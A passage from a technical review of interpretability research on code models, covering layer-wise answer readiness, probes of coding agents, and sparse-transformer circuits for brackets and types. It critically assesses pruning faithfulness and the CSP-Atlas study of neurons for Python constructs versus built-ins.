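Here $z_{\text{patch}}$ holds the scores with the copied hidden state, and $z_{\text{base}}$ holds the scores without it. If the correct digit ranks first and the probe is correct at the same layer, the answer is ready.

In Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, which has 28 layers, an answer became ready on average 10.7 layers after it became available. Chen and colleagues call this interval "brewing". Across the 16 models, it took up 24% to 42% of each model's depth.

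Some of that delay follows from the definitions. An answer can't be ready before it is available, because readiness requires the probe to be right. When Chen and colleagues dropped that requirement, the probe was right before the answer was ready, or at the same layer, in 74% of programs, and the order was reversed in about a quarter. Counting from the first correct layer also means that a lucky guess can make an answer seem available too early. Some digits are more common answers than others, and probes on the first 15% of layers already scored between 20% and 72%, depending on the model and task. The average delay stayed at around 10 layers when Chen and colleagues required three correct layers in a row, but a guess based on common answers could easily repeat across neighbouring layers. The delay is probably real, but 10.7 layers is a rough figure.

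A separate experiment supports the idea that something changes when an answer becomes ready. Chen and colleagues copied hidden states into a different prompt and let the model choose any token in its vocabulary. Hidden states from a few layers before readiness produced the correct digit 3–18% of the time, depending on the task and layer. Those from the layer where the answer became ready produced it 20–44% of the time.

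The two measures also show where a computation goes wrong. These are the results for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, leaving out the few programs (at most 6% per task) whose answer never became available:

| Task | Ready, and final answer right | Ready, but final answer wrong | Never ready |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass a value along unchanged | 70.8% | 13.8% | 15.3% |
| Choose a branch | 59.2% | 22.7% | 18.1% |
| Arithmetic | 26.2% | 35.6% | 38.2% |
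| Nested function calls | 27.7% | 28.9% | 43.4% |
| Loop | 35.5% | 31.1% | 33.3% |
| The same loop written out line by line | 28.0% | 26.7% | 45.3% |

In arithmetic, the model often reaches the right digit in an earlier layer but then outputs a wrong one. This happened in 25% of programs with two arithmetic steps and 48% of programs with four. Chen and colleagues tried to correct these errors by blending the earlier, correct hidden state into the hidden state two layers later. Across the tasks, this corrected an average of 48% of the wrong answers they tested. But it also made many right answers wrong, and in arithmetic only 60% of the right answers stayed right. Blending in a hidden state from a program with a different answer would have shown how many of the corrections were due to disruption alone.

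The last two rows of the table are the most relevant to syntax and semantics because their programs do the same thing and differ only in form. A model that represented only behaviour should handle them alike. The answer became available at about the same depth in both, but less often when the loop was written out.

For loops like `advance`, Chen and colleagues traced the difference to late feed-forward layers. In 70 written-out programs that the model got wrong, they replaced the feed-forward outputs of layers 25 and 26 with those from the matching loop. This closed 83% of the gap in the correct digit's score but corrected only 13 of the 70 answers. Replacing the output of layer 26 alone closed 60% of the gap, compared with 30% when the replacement came from an unrelated program. So a good part of the effect depends on using the matching program, although the two-layer replacement has no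 such control.

These findings concern only the final answer. Chen and colleagues didn't probe for the intermediate pairs, such as (6, 3) and (3, 7), so their results don't show whether the models work through the loop step by step or reach the digit some other way.

### Coding agents and code they haven't written yet

A coding agent is a language model that works on a software project over many steps, reading files, editing code and running tests. In *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents*, Silva, Tu and Monperrus (2026) recorded 22,714 runs by two such models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Laguna-XS.2, on 1,231 tasks from the benchmarks SWE-Bench-Verified and SWE-Bench-Pro. After every edit, they checked whether the code parsed or compiled, whether it passed all the tests, whether it failed fewer tests than at the start, and whether it broke a test that had passed before. They then trained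 linear probes to predict each property from the models' hidden states, and tested the probes on tasks not used in training.

The reported measure is the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a probe scores a random positive case higher than a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5. The best probe for whether code passed all the tests reached 0.83 in Qwen3.6 and 0.73 in Laguna, with the strongest results in the middle layers. Probes for full and partial correctness still scored between 0.63 and 0.78 on the benchmark they hadn't been trained on. Probes could barely detect whether the code parsed on SWE-Bench-Verified, where over 92% of the versions parsed, but reached 0.78 on SWE-Bench-Pro, which has more languages and many more failures. Comparing these scores therefore gives little evidence about whether the models represent behaviour better than syntax.

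Probes trained on shuffled labels scored 0.50, which shows that the signal is real but not that it comes from a representation of the program. An agent that has just run the tests has the results in its context, and the probes may be detecting those. A probe could also beat chance on three of the four properties just by detecting whether the agent had started editing. Before the first edit, the code can't have fewer failing tests than at the start or any newly broken ones, and it doesn't yet pass them all, because the task is to fix it. Comparing them with a classifier given only the step number and the latest test output would show how much the probes add.

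Silva and colleagues also trained probes to predict the same properties several steps ahead. For Laguna, the probes for full correctness had an AUC of about 0.77 on SWE-Bench-Verified and 0.82 on SWE-Bench-Pro for the current code. The AUC fell to about 0.55 and 0.65 for the code 25 steps later, then levelled off, at 0.52 and 0.60 for the code 50 steps later. They conclude that agents represent the outcomes of edits up to about 25 steps before making them.

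But the median run has 52 steps and only two edits, and each version of the code keeps its label until the next edit, so the code often hasn't changed 25 steps later. The longer runs in this experiment may contain more edits. Jin and Rinard faced the same problem when they probed for the robot's future states, so they compared their probes with a guess that nothing would change. Two commands ahead, that guess scored 75.6%, and only their strongest probe beat it, with 77.3%. This is a demanding comparison because the guess started from the robot's true current state.

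Silva and colleagues report no such comparison. An AUC that stays at 0.60 even 50 steps ahead could also reflect something that doesn't change during a run, such as how hard the task is. Testing only cases where an edit changes the label before the predicted step would help show whether the hidden states anticipate new code or mostly reflect the current code and the difficulty of the task. Silva and colleagues also state that their probes don't show whether an agent uses the information.

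## How do small transparent models keep track of brackets and types?

A probe can show that a hidden state contains information about a program, but not how the model computed it. This computation is hard to trace in an ordinary transformer because almost every weight is nonzero and each neuron connects to a large part of the residual stream. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, an OpenAI study, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on Python with most of these connections removed, then searched each model for the smallest part that could do a given task.

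### Sparse training and pruning

Most of the models have 8 layers and hidden states of 2,048 numbers. After every training step, Gao and colleagues kept the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They kept all the weights at first, then gradually reduced the share during the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero at the end of training. The models were trained on code written by GPT-4 models, part of which is deliberately simple and repetitive.

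The design also includes a table that scores every possible next token from the current token alone. The model can therefore use the simplest surface statistics, such as which token usually follows `return`, without devoting its few weights to them.

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks in which the model chooses between two next tokens. Some depend on grammar, some on meaning and some on habits of naming:

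| Task | Choice | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Close a list | `]` or `]]` | How deeply the list is nested |
| Continue a loop header | `in` or `:` | Whether the loop is a `for` or a `while` |
| Use a variable | `.add` or `+=` | Whether it started as a set or a string |
| Open a file | `'r'` (read) or `'w'` (write) | The name of the file |

To find the circuit for a task, the researchers gave every node an on/off switch. A node is a neuron, a channel in an attention head, or a point where a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream. Switching a node off fixes it at its average value over the training data, so it carries no information about the current program. The researchers then used an optimiser to search for the smallest set of nodes that kept the task loss at 0.15, or about 86% probability on the right token. The circuit consists of those nodes and the nonzero weights between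 them, called edges.

At any given loss, circuits in a sparse model were roughly 16 times smaller than those in a dense model that was equally good at predicting code. However, sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times more computing power than dense ones of similar ability. Gao and colleagues couldn't keep them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and a November 2026 survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, still describes this as a challenge.

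### Nesting depth as an average

In the bracket task, the model has to close a flat list with `]` and a nested one with `]]`. Gao and colleagues describe a circuit of 7 nodes and 4 edges that works in three steps:

1. The embedding of `[` switches on a few channels that act as bracket detectors.
2. An attention head in layer 2 gives every token so far about the same weight. Its output is therefore the average of the bracket signal over the whole context.
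3. A head in layer 4 turns this average into a yes-or-no answer. It has an attention sink, a fixed extra option that absorbs the attention when no token scores high enough. In a flat list the sink wins and the head adds almost nothing. In a nested list the tokens win, and the head writes a signal that favours `]]`.

The depth signal is therefore roughly

$$\frac{\text{opening brackets so far}}{\text{tokens so far}}$$

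Suppose the threshold is 0.15. Ten tokens into a flat list, the model has read one opening bracket, so the signal is 0.1 and the model writes `]`. Ten tokens into a list that starts with `[[`, the signal is 0.2 and the model writes `]]`. But if the inner list reaches 20 tokens, the signal drops to 0.1, and we would expect the model to write `]` by mistake.

Gao and colleagues found this error in both the complete model and the pruned circuit, and the error closely tracked the strength of the depth signal. They also predicted that an unmatched `[` in a comment before a flat list would raise the signal, and adding one did make the model write `]]`. These are good tests of the explanation because the model's usual accuracy alone gives little reason to expect either failure.

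The 7-node diagram simplifies what the model does. In the full model, layer 3 amplifies the depth signal and the last feed-forward layer helps turn it into a prediction. Gao and colleagues removed both and rescaled two values to compensate. They found that the removed part of layer 3 was mostly redundant. Replacing its contribution to the depth signal with a multiple of layer 2's raised the model's general loss by 0.0007, while deleting the contribution raised it by 0.004.

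On one reading, the circuit represents syntax. It computes a single quantity that applies to lists with any contents, does not depend on the last token, and has different values outside a list, inside a flat list and inside a nested list. Later layers use this quantity to choose a grammatical ending.

On the other reading, the circuit measures how common a character is in the recent text. It counts brackets in comments, which Python's grammar ignores. The published description also mentions no step that subtracts closing brackets. If there is no such step, a harmless line such as `x = [5]` before the list should also raise the signal. Given the failures, this second reading describes the mechanism better. The model gets a useful estimate of nesting depth from a surface statistic, without matching brackets the way a parser does.

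A probe for bracket depth might not reveal the difference. When Jiang probed Pythia-160M for it in real Python functions, accuracy was already 85.9% at the input layer, because most code is shallowly nested.

Dense models of similar ability also make errors on long lists, according to Gao and colleagues. Those models may average too, but long inputs can cause errors for other reasons, and nobody has traced this error through a dense model's weights.

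Some evidence suggests that larger dense models work differently. In *Failure by Interference*, Rai, Moran and colleagues (2025) tested seven of them, with 124 million to 7 billion parameters, on prompts such as `print(str(str(123`, where the answer is `)))`. All seven could close one or two brackets, but most did badly on three or four, and the GPT-2 models never got four right. Rai and colleagues then measured which answer each attention head and neuron favoured. Most were reliable for only one number of brackets. But one head in CodeLlama-7B was right almost 100% of the time on all four versions of the task, while the whole model averaged 96%. When they amplified the more reliable components, some models' accuracy rose from 0% to about 100%.

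A dense model can contain a good mechanism and still make mistakes because the combined effect of many worse ones outweighs it. CodeLlama's best head attends mostly to the first function name whose bracket is still open, which seems closer to parsing than averaging would be. But none of the prompts closes a bracket before the gap, so the experiment doesn't show whether the head distinguishes open brackets from closed ones.

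### Is `current` a set or a string?

The type task uses programs like this one:

```python
current = set()
for word in words:
    current
```

The next token should be `.add`, because Python adds items to a set with `current.add(word)`. If the first line were `current = ""`, the next token should be `+=`, because Python strings have no `add` method. The two versions of each program differ only in this initial value, so the correct choice depends on static semantics.

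Gao and colleagues believe the model solves the task in two hops:

1. At `set()`, which is a single token for this model, a head in layer 4 attends to recent tokens and copies in the name `current`. The hidden state there now holds both the value and the name it belongs to.
2. At the final `current`, a head in layer 6 looks for an earlier position that carries the same name. It finds the `set()` token and copies its information to the end of the program, where the model uses it to predict `.add`.

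The first hop is necessary because the value comes after the first `current`, so the model has to attach the name to the value instead. Wu and colleagues found that values moved forward through assignments similarly in their toy programs.

This arguably counts as semantics because the model retrieves the value by the variable's name, and Python also links a later use of `current` to the assignment that gave it a value. A model that relied only on which words are common near `.add` wouldn't need to make that link.

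But the second hop retrieves a token. As described, the circuit finds what followed the same name earlier, copies it forward, and relies on a learnt association between `set()` and `.add`. This doesn't require a concept of a set that also covers `{1, 2}` or a set returned by a function. Copying of this kind could also explain much of the success of Gorgone and Carcassi's type probes.

The evidence that the model links a name to its value is stronger than the evidence that it represents types, but even the link needs more testing. In the version that Gao and colleagues traced, the variable is always called `current`, so the task doesn't require the model to tell variables apart. They also used a version with varying names, but they don't describe its circuit step by step. Adding another variable of the opposite type, or reassigning `current` halfway through, would help. A model that applies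 Python's rule should follow the latest assignment to the right name, while a model that copies a nearby `set()` or `""` would sometimes pick the wrong one.

### Did pruning find the real mechanism?

Gao and colleagues found that their circuits were both sufficient and necessary for the task, as measured by ablation. The model could still do the task when they froze everything outside a circuit at its average value, but performance collapsed when they froze only the circuit's few nodes.

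Using averages avoids a problem with a common alternative, which is to swap activations between the two versions of a prompt and see what changes the answer. In the type task, both versions contain the same variable name, so swapping would not reveal that the circuit has to carry the name.

These tests cover one task at a time, and Gao and colleagues don't report whether removing the bracket circuit leaves the type task intact, or vice versa. The circuits therefore don't show a double dissociation between syntax and semantics. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the circuits also fail a stricter standard called causal scrubbing, which requires the result to stay the same when an irrelevant node's value is replaced with any value it takes on real code, not just its average.

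Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the pruning method can produce circuits the original model doesn't use. Drori trained two-layer sparse models on simple English stories and found that they did usually have smaller circuits than a dense model. But there were several signs that the circuits were misleading:

- Pruning could find a circuit for a nonsense task. After "when rita went to the woods," the model had to say "when", and after the same sentence about Leo it had to say "is". About 30 nodes were enough for over 95% accuracy, compared with around 10 for the sensible task of choosing "he" or "she".
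- In the original model, one attention head looked back at the name. In the pruned circuit, the same head attended to every token equally and still got the right answer.
- Some nodes changed their role. One node was positive on male names in the original model and negative on female names after pruning.
- Circuits could generalise differently from the model. In "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", the pronoun should match the first name. Drori pruned only on sentences with one male and one female name, and many runs produced a circuit that chose the opposite gender to the second name. When both names had the same gender, these circuits gave the right pronoun a probability near zero, while the full model's average was 81%.

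The last result is the most worrying for the type circuit. It shows that pruning on a narrow set of prompts can select a shortcut even when the full model follows the proper rule. If every test program has one obvious literal, pruning may keep only the parts of the model that find it and remove the parts that handle harder cases.

Drori's setup differs from OpenAI's in ways that could matter, though. The models have two layers and process English, and Drori switched nodes off by setting them to zero, which gave smaller circuits than using averages. Drori accepts that averages might have given more faithful circuits, but says they would have required around 100 nodes for a simple pronoun task. A commenter under the post, apparently from Gao's team, reports that averages generally gave smaller circuits in their own experiments. The commenter doesn't dismiss the objection, however, and calls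 the evidence that nodes change their behaviour "very crisp".

Another commenter suggested that pruning can mislead because errors can cancel when a researcher switches off many nodes at once, and an optimiser can search for a combination in which they do. The commenter proposed letting an adversary choose which of the supposedly irrelevant nodes to switch off. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) built this idea into a method for splitting a model's weights into components. They require the important components to be sufficient whichever of the others remain switched on. In the post announcing the paper, they report that the adversary seemed important for identifying the right components, and that this casts some doubt on the circuits most other methods find.

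The objection affects the bracket circuit less than the type circuit. Gao and colleagues used the bracket circuit to predict new errors, then found them in the complete model, which would be unlikely if the mechanism were an artifact of pruning. They report no comparable prediction for the type circuit and describe it more cautiously.

They also have early evidence connecting sparse and dense models. They trained a sparse model together with "bridges", which translate its activations into those of a dense model and back. One channel in the sparse model was strongly negative throughout lines starting with `if`, `while` or `except`, which all end in a colon. They took a prompt ending in `return True`, changed this channel to the value it has after `while True`, and passed the change through the bridge to the dense model, which became more likely to write a colon. This suggests that the dense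 model also tracks what kind of line it is in, although the effect was smaller than in a similar experiment with quotation marks.

### What single weights respond to

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) set one weight to zero without pruning the model for a task. They then ran the model on ordinary code and found the tokens where its predictions changed most. A language model wrote a short Python function to describe those places, such as one that checks whether the token is a digit.

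To test a description of a weight, they restored the weight only at the places the description picked out. The description passed if this undid at least 75% of the damage, restoring the weight everywhere else undid no more than 25%, and both results held up on new text. In OpenAI's sparse model, 15% of the nonzero weights they sampled had a description that passed. The figure was 9.6% for Drori's sparse model, 1.5% for Drori's dense one and 0.4% for Pythia-70M, a small dense model trained on general text.

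This supports the claim that sparse training makes a model's parts easier to understand, and Drori's objection doesn't apply because nobody chose the weights to fit a task. It supports claims about any particular circuit less strongly, because the method shows when a weight matters but not what it computes, and 85% of the sampled weights in the best model didn't pass.

Most of the descriptions concern a single token, and few extend beyond two or three neighbouring tokens. None describes a state such as being inside an open string. At the level of single weights, the model looks more like a collection of token detectors than a parser. Larger structure could still come from combining these detectors, as the bracket circuit combines a detector for `[` with an average. The descriptions were also based on only eight tokens of context on each side, so they were unlikely to capture nesting depth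 in a long list.

One weight in the circuit that closes strings shows how much context can matter. Its effect depends on whether a quotation mark opens or closes a string, which can't be determined from the mark alone. The best description based only on the current token scored −0.98, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.75 is a pass. Also using the previous eight tokens raised the score to 0.83.

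Another weight in the same model, in layer 6, matters almost exclusively at the words `import` and `from`. It could be part of a representation of import statements, or it could just detect those two words. Wilam tested this ambiguity across 106 Python concepts in a sparse model that OpenAI released.

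## Do statements and built-in names use different neurons?

In *CSP-Atlas*, Wilam looked for the neurons that respond to each of 43 constructs in Python's syntax tree, such as For and Import, and to each of 63 built-ins, such as `int` and `print`. Wilam then checked whether the same neurons also respond to the corresponding word on its own. More than half of the strongest neurons for statements in one layer did not respond to the word alone, while all of those for built-ins did.

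Gao and colleagues trained this eight-layer model with most of its weights set to zero. OpenAI's *Sparse Model from Gao et al. 2025*, the card that accompanies the weights, identifies it as the model in which they traced the circuits for brackets and variable binding. Each feed-forward layer outputs 2,048 numbers, and a "neuron" here is one of those numbers. Training also kept only about a quarter of the activations nonzero at each point, so treating a neuron as simply on or off is more reasonable here than in an ordinary transformer.

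### From programs to sets of neurons

Wilam generated short programs that each contain one construct and one built-in, with 50 programs for every pair. A program for the pair For and `int` might convert the items of a list to integers inside a loop. The programs vary in details that shouldn't matter. The variable names come from areas such as finance or biology, the code sits at the top level or inside a function or method, and some programs have unrelated lines before or after.

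Wilam ran each program through the model and recorded the feed-forward outputs at the last token only, since attention can carry information from the whole program to that token. A neuron is active on a program if the absolute value of its output exceeds a threshold ε, which Wilam set at 0.001, 0.1 and 0.5. It counts as active for a pair if it is active on at least a share C of the 50 programs, where C is 20%, 50% or 80%.

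The next step, which Wilam calls marginalisation, keeps only the neurons that are active in every context. For the construct `For`, these are the neurons that are active whichever built-in appears in the program. This removes neurons that respond to `range` but should keep those that respond to loops. For `int`, the step keeps the neurons that are active whichever construct appears with it. The remaining set, $A$, is the concept's "universal circuit".

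A neuron in For's circuit could still be responding to the word `for`. Wilam therefore wrote checker prompts, about 50 per concept, which are valid programs that contain the word but not the concept. For `break`, they include `msg = "for break results"`, a comment that says `break`, the variable name `breakdown_count` and the dictionary key in `{"break": True}`. The neurons active in at least a share C of the checker prompts form a second set, $B$. Comparing the sets gives three groups:

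- $A \setminus B$, the concept-only neurons, which are active for the construct but not for the bare word
- $A \cap B$, the shared neurons, which are active for both
- $B \setminus A$, the token-only neurons, which are active for the bare word but not reliably for the construct

The concept fraction is the share of the circuit in the concept-only group:

$$\text{concept fraction} = \frac{|A \setminus B|}{|A|}$$

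Here is an invented example with nine neurons and one program per row:

| Program | Active neurons |
|---|---|
| `for k in list(d): ...` | 1, 2, 3, 5 |
| `for i in range(9): ...` | 1, 2, 3, 6 |
| `for s in rows: n += int(s)` | 1, 2, 3, 4, 9 |
| `if isinstance(x, int): ...` | 1, 4, 8 |
| `x = int(s)` | 1, 4, 9 |
| `note = "wait for me"` | 1, 3, 7 |
| `note = "int column"` | 1, 4 |

The three loops have neurons 1, 2 and 3 in common, so these are For's circuit. The string containing `for` activates neurons 1 and 3, so only neuron 2 is concept-only and the concept fraction is 1/3. The three programs that use `int` have neurons 1 and 4 in common. The string containing `int` activates both, so the concept fraction for `int` is zero.

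### Results by layer and threshold

Wilam had checker prompts for 24 constructs and 34 built-ins, and divided the constructs into two groups. Six are single statements with no nested body: Import, ImportFrom, Break, Continue, Pass and Assert. The other 18 include For, While, If, Return and FunctionDef. These are the average concept fractions, in percent, with ε at 0.001 and C at 80%:

| Layer | Six single statements | 18 other keyword constructs | 34 built-ins |
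|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.1 | 4.7 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 2 | 4.9 | 3.2 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 23.1 | 6.3 | 1.8 |
| 4 | 26.9 | 8.4 | 4.9 |
| 5 | 30.4 | 9.0 | 3.0 |
| 6 | 23.4 | 9.7 | 4.4 |
| 7 | 17.6 | 6.1 | 2.6 |

In layer 1, almost every neuron in a circuit also responds to the bare word. After that, the six single statements diverge from the rest, while the other constructs stay much closer to the built-ins. In layer 4, for example, the figures are 8.4% for loops, functions and similar constructs and 4.9% for built-ins. At this threshold, the six single statements account for a large part of the gap between statements and built-ins.

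The gap widens when only strongly active neurons count. These are averages for all 24 constructs and all 34 built-ins, with ranges covering the three values of C:

| Threshold ε | Constructs | Built-ins |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1.6–8.3% | 0.4–2.4% |
| 0.1 | 8.5% | 1.5–1.6% |
| 0.5 | 9.8–9.9% | 0.3–0.5% |

Constructs score higher than built-ins at all nine settings, by a factor of between 3 and 33.

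The range in the first row shows a weakness in the definition of "concept-only". With C at 80%, a neuron counts as responding to the bare word only if at least 40 of the 50 checker prompts activate it. A neuron that responds to `break` in strings, comments and dictionary keys, but not in longer variable names, could therefore be wrongly counted as a neuron for the construct. With C at 20%, ten checker prompts are enough to exclude it, and the average for constructs falls from 8.3% to 1.6%. The circuits also change with C, so the stricter exclusion may not explain the whole drop. At the highest threshold, the choice of C makes almost no difference, so the strongly active neurons are better evidence that the model distinguishes a construct from its keyword.

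Wilam arranges the concepts in four tiers, according to how much the token alone gives away:

| Tier | Members | Concept fraction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 constructs without a keyword, such as Assign, Call and ListComp | Not measured |
| 2 | The six single statements | About 30% at the low threshold, 62.5% at the high one |
| 3 | The 18 other keyword constructs | 6–10% at the low threshold, 58% at the high one |
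| 4 | 63 built-ins | Near zero |

Only the middle of this ranking is based entirely on measurements. Wilam puts the constructs without keywords at the top, assuming that the model must encode a construct structurally if no word marks it. But brackets and operators can identify a construct just as a keyword does, and checker prompts with those symbols in a string could have tested the assumption. At the bottom of the ranking, 29 of the 63 built-ins have no checker prompts, according to the data card on Hugging Face, so their concept fractions are unknown too.

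### Ten neurons out of sixteen

The most striking figure in the study, 62.5%, comes from layer 5 with ε at 0.5 and C at 80%. These are the counts behind it:

| Group | Concept-only | Shared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six single statements | 10 | 6 | 16 |
| 18 other keyword constructs | 32 | 23 | 55 |
| 34 built-ins | 0 | 36 | 36 |

The 62.5% figure is 10 neurons out of 16, added up over six constructs. Each circuit has fewer than three neurons on average, out of a possible 2,048. The total counts a neuron once for every construct whose circuit contains it, so if the six circuits overlap a lot, as Wilam's clustering suggests, the 10 could be as few as two different neurons. The 32 neurons for the other constructs are firmer evidence because there are more of them and they come from 18 constructs.

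Layer 5 is also atypical. Across both groups of constructs, 42 of the 71 neurons in layer 5 (59%) are concept-only, compared with an average of 9.8% at the same setting. If that average weights all eight layers equally, the other seven average only about 3%.

The shared column lists 6 neurons for 6 constructs, 23 for 18 and 36 for 34, which is close to one per concept in every group. Each concept could have its own neuron that detects its word. The published totals would also fit a single neuron that is strongly active at the end of nearly any program, like neuron 1 in the invented example, because it would appear once in every circuit and account for 58 of the 65 shared neurons. If there is such a neuron, the built-in circuits in layer 5 would contain almost nothing about built-ins, and Wilam would be wrong to call them "token-driven".

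An always-active neuron would also undermine another of Wilam's findings, that all 106 concepts have a non-empty circuit at every setting. Wilam argues that if the model didn't encode the concepts, the intersections would be empty, as they would for random sets of the same density. But real activations aren't random like this, and a single always-active neuron would keep every intersection non-empty. A fairer baseline would intersect the neurons active in the same number of programs, chosen without regard to concept. Wilam has released the sets for every concept and layer, so anyone can check how many different neurons they contain.

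Wilam also wrongly describes the 1,276 pairs as every combination of 43 constructs and 63 built-ins, which would be 2,709 pairs. The number of programs, 63,800, confirms that there were 1,276 pairs, so more than half of the possible combinations are missing. Wilam doesn't say which ones or why. On average, a construct appeared with about 30 built-ins and a built-in with about 20 constructs. Intersecting over fewer contexts removes fewer neurons, so differences in circuit size could partly reflect how many pairs each concept appeared in.

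### Do the single statements form a group of their own?

Wilam also compared the concepts' neuron sets using Jaccard similarity, the number of neurons that two sets share divided by the number that appear in either. A clustering algorithm divided the 106 concepts into four groups by their concept-only neurons and put the six single statements in the same group. Wilam points out that `break` and `import` do unrelated things, and concludes that the model organises constructs by their computational structure rather than their meaning. The six share "atomicity", which means being one statement with no nested body.

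The six form a single group only in layer 3. In later layers, including layer 5, they form at least two groups but remain closer to one another than to other concepts.

Another of Wilam's analyses counts the layers in which a concept's similarity to its nearest neighbours is significantly higher than chance. Break has the most, with three, followed by ImportFrom and Assert, while Continue, Import and Pass tie with many other concepts. Three layers is weak evidence. With a 5% significance level and eight independent layers, a concept would reach three by chance about 0.6% of the time, so the probability that at least one of the 106 concepts did would be nearly 50%. Adjacent layers are probably correlated, which makes it even more likely that a concept would be significant in several layers by chance.

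Atomicity also doesn't separate these six statements from the rest of Python. The Python documentation's *Simple statements* lists all six among the statements that fit within a single logical line, but it also lists `return` and ordinary and augmented assignment. Wilam groups Return with constructs that need "bodies, targets, or structural dependencies". `return` can appear only inside a function, but `break` can likewise appear only inside a loop, and `assert` needs an expression, which `return` doesn't. If the model had a group for statements without bodies, Return, Assign and AugAssign should belong to it. A simple test would be to check where they fall in layer 3.

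The prompts could have produced some of the similarity. `break`, `continue` and `pass` take no arguments, so each program has to use its built-in in a separate statement. If the generator handled these cases the same way, the programs may have similar endings, and Wilam recorded activations only at the end.

If the group is real and atomicity explains it, the group would be evidence that the model organises constructs by syntax, because grammar determines whether a statement can contain a nested block. Wilam's word "computational" suggests something closer to runtime behaviour, which the study didn't test.

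### Why built-ins might score zero whatever the model knows

The result for built-ins is the part of the study most directly relevant to semantics, but the method may have made that result almost inevitable.

In the invented example, neuron 9 is active when `int` converts a value and neuron 8 when `int` serves as a type to check against. Both would be good candidates for representing what `int` means, but the intersection removes them because it keeps only neurons active in all three programs, and no single role of `int` occurs in all three. Wilam acknowledges this in discussing `print`, whose role in any particular context is "stripped away by design". The intersection removes much less of what represents a construct. Swapping `list` for `range` changes a name in the loop header, but the program still has a loop with a target and an indented body.

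Reading activations only at the last token makes this worse. Right after a loop header, the model has to predict an indented block, so information about the loop is useful there. The fact that `int` appeared some lines earlier is much less useful for predicting what comes after the end of the program, especially if unrelated code comes in between. The model may still represent `int` well at the position where the name occurs.

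Another problem is that the checker prompts don't test built-ins the way they test constructs. For constructs, they separate the word from its grammatical role. An equivalent test for built-ins would separate the name from what it refers to, but Wilam's checkers move the name out of working code, for instance into a string or comment. Because `int` nearly always refers to the integer type in ordinary code, no checker prompt shows the name in its normal position with a different meaning.

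The score of zero is suspicious. A strong neuron in layer 5 that was active whenever `int` appeared as code, but inactive when it appeared inside a string, would have counted as concept-only. A model that closes its strings correctly must distinguish code from quoted text somewhere. The measurement evidently does not detect that distinction for built-ins, so it could easily miss their meanings too.

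The follow-up study, *What, Where, and How*, repeats the method on larger models. In it, Wilam lists the near-zero scores for built-ins as "calibration negatives", cases where the method should find nothing. That is a sensible way to use the scores, but if the method has to produce them to work properly, they can't also be a discovery about the model.

Wilam recorded only the feed-forward outputs, so the method can miss mechanisms that work through attention heads, such as Gao and colleagues' circuit for `set()` and `""`. This model can therefore have a mechanism that uses a built-in type to choose the right method name, even though the built-ins score close to zero.

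Using absolute values also hides differences in sign. Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026), in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*, describe a visualiser for the sparse model's neurons. One example neuron has its largest positive activations on the keyword `for` and its largest negative ones on the built-in `sorted`. Under Wilam's definition, a coordinate that behaved this way would be active for both. The example neuron is inside a feed-forward layer, whereas Wilam used the layer's outputs, but an output coordinate could behave the same way.

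Lin and colleagues also found that strings, comments and variable names with words the model hadn't seen in training gave uninterpretable activations, so they simplified the code before building the visualiser. Many of Wilam's checker prompts put keywords in these places. Some neurons may be missing from $B$ because the text is unusual, and the published examples are also much shorter than a typical loop or function. The built-ins are a partial control, since their checkers use the same five formats and produced no concept-only neurons in layer 5. Unfamiliar text alone therefore can't explain the result for statements, but it could still contribute, because a construct such as For determines a program's layout in a way that a built-in doesn't.

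### What kind of separation is this?

CSP-Atlas provides some evidence that particular neurons in one layer represent a construct separately from its keyword. This is a version of the third sense of separation, in which different neurons carry different information, but it separates syntax from tokens rather than from semantics. Separating syntax from semantics in this sense would also require neurons that carry meaning, and the study found none whose responses it could distinguish from responses to words.

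It doesn't show that statements and built-ins use different neurons either. The concept fraction compares each construct only with its own keyword, so it doesn't compare the neurons for `For` with those for `int`. Only the clustering compares statements with built-ins, and Wilam doesn't report how much the two groups overlap.

Wilam also didn't switch off any neurons, so the study doesn't show whether the model uses the ones Wilam identified. The follow-up includes ablations, but in a different model.

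### A test that changes what the name refers to

A better test would leave a built-in's name in its normal grammatical position and change what it refers to. Python's scope rules make this possible with almost no change to the text:

```python
class Box:
    len = int
    def size(self, s):
        return len(s)
```

```python
class Box:
    def size(self, s):
        len = int
        return len(s)
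```

The two versions contain the same four lines, apart from the position and indentation of `len = int`. `Box().size("10")` returns 2 in the first version and 10 in the second. Under a rule in Python's *Execution model*, names defined in a class body are not visible inside its methods, so the `len` in the last line of the first version is still the built-in, even though the code has just assigned `int` to that name.

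If a layer records only the name, or only that it is reassigned nearby, its output at the final `len` should be nearly the same in both versions. A consistent difference could mean that the model tracks what `len` refers to, but could also come from the change in layout. Moving an irrelevant line such as `top = int` in the same way would measure the effect of layout alone. The comparison should use the hidden state at `len` or just after it, and include both attention and feed-forward outputs.

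Researchers could also keep the meaning and change the name. After `size = len`, the call `size(w)` does the same thing as `len(w)` without containing the word `len`. This is the reverse of Wilam's checkers, which contain the word without the concept. A neuron that represents measuring length should be active at `size(w)` after this assignment, but not after `size = int`.

Pairs like these would fit into Wilam's pipeline. Programs where `len` is the built-in would supply $A$, and programs where the same call uses a reassigned `len` would supply $B$. It would also help to intersect neurons only across programs that use a built-in in the same role. Otherwise, the neurons for converting a value with `int` could be left out because another program uses `int` in a type check.

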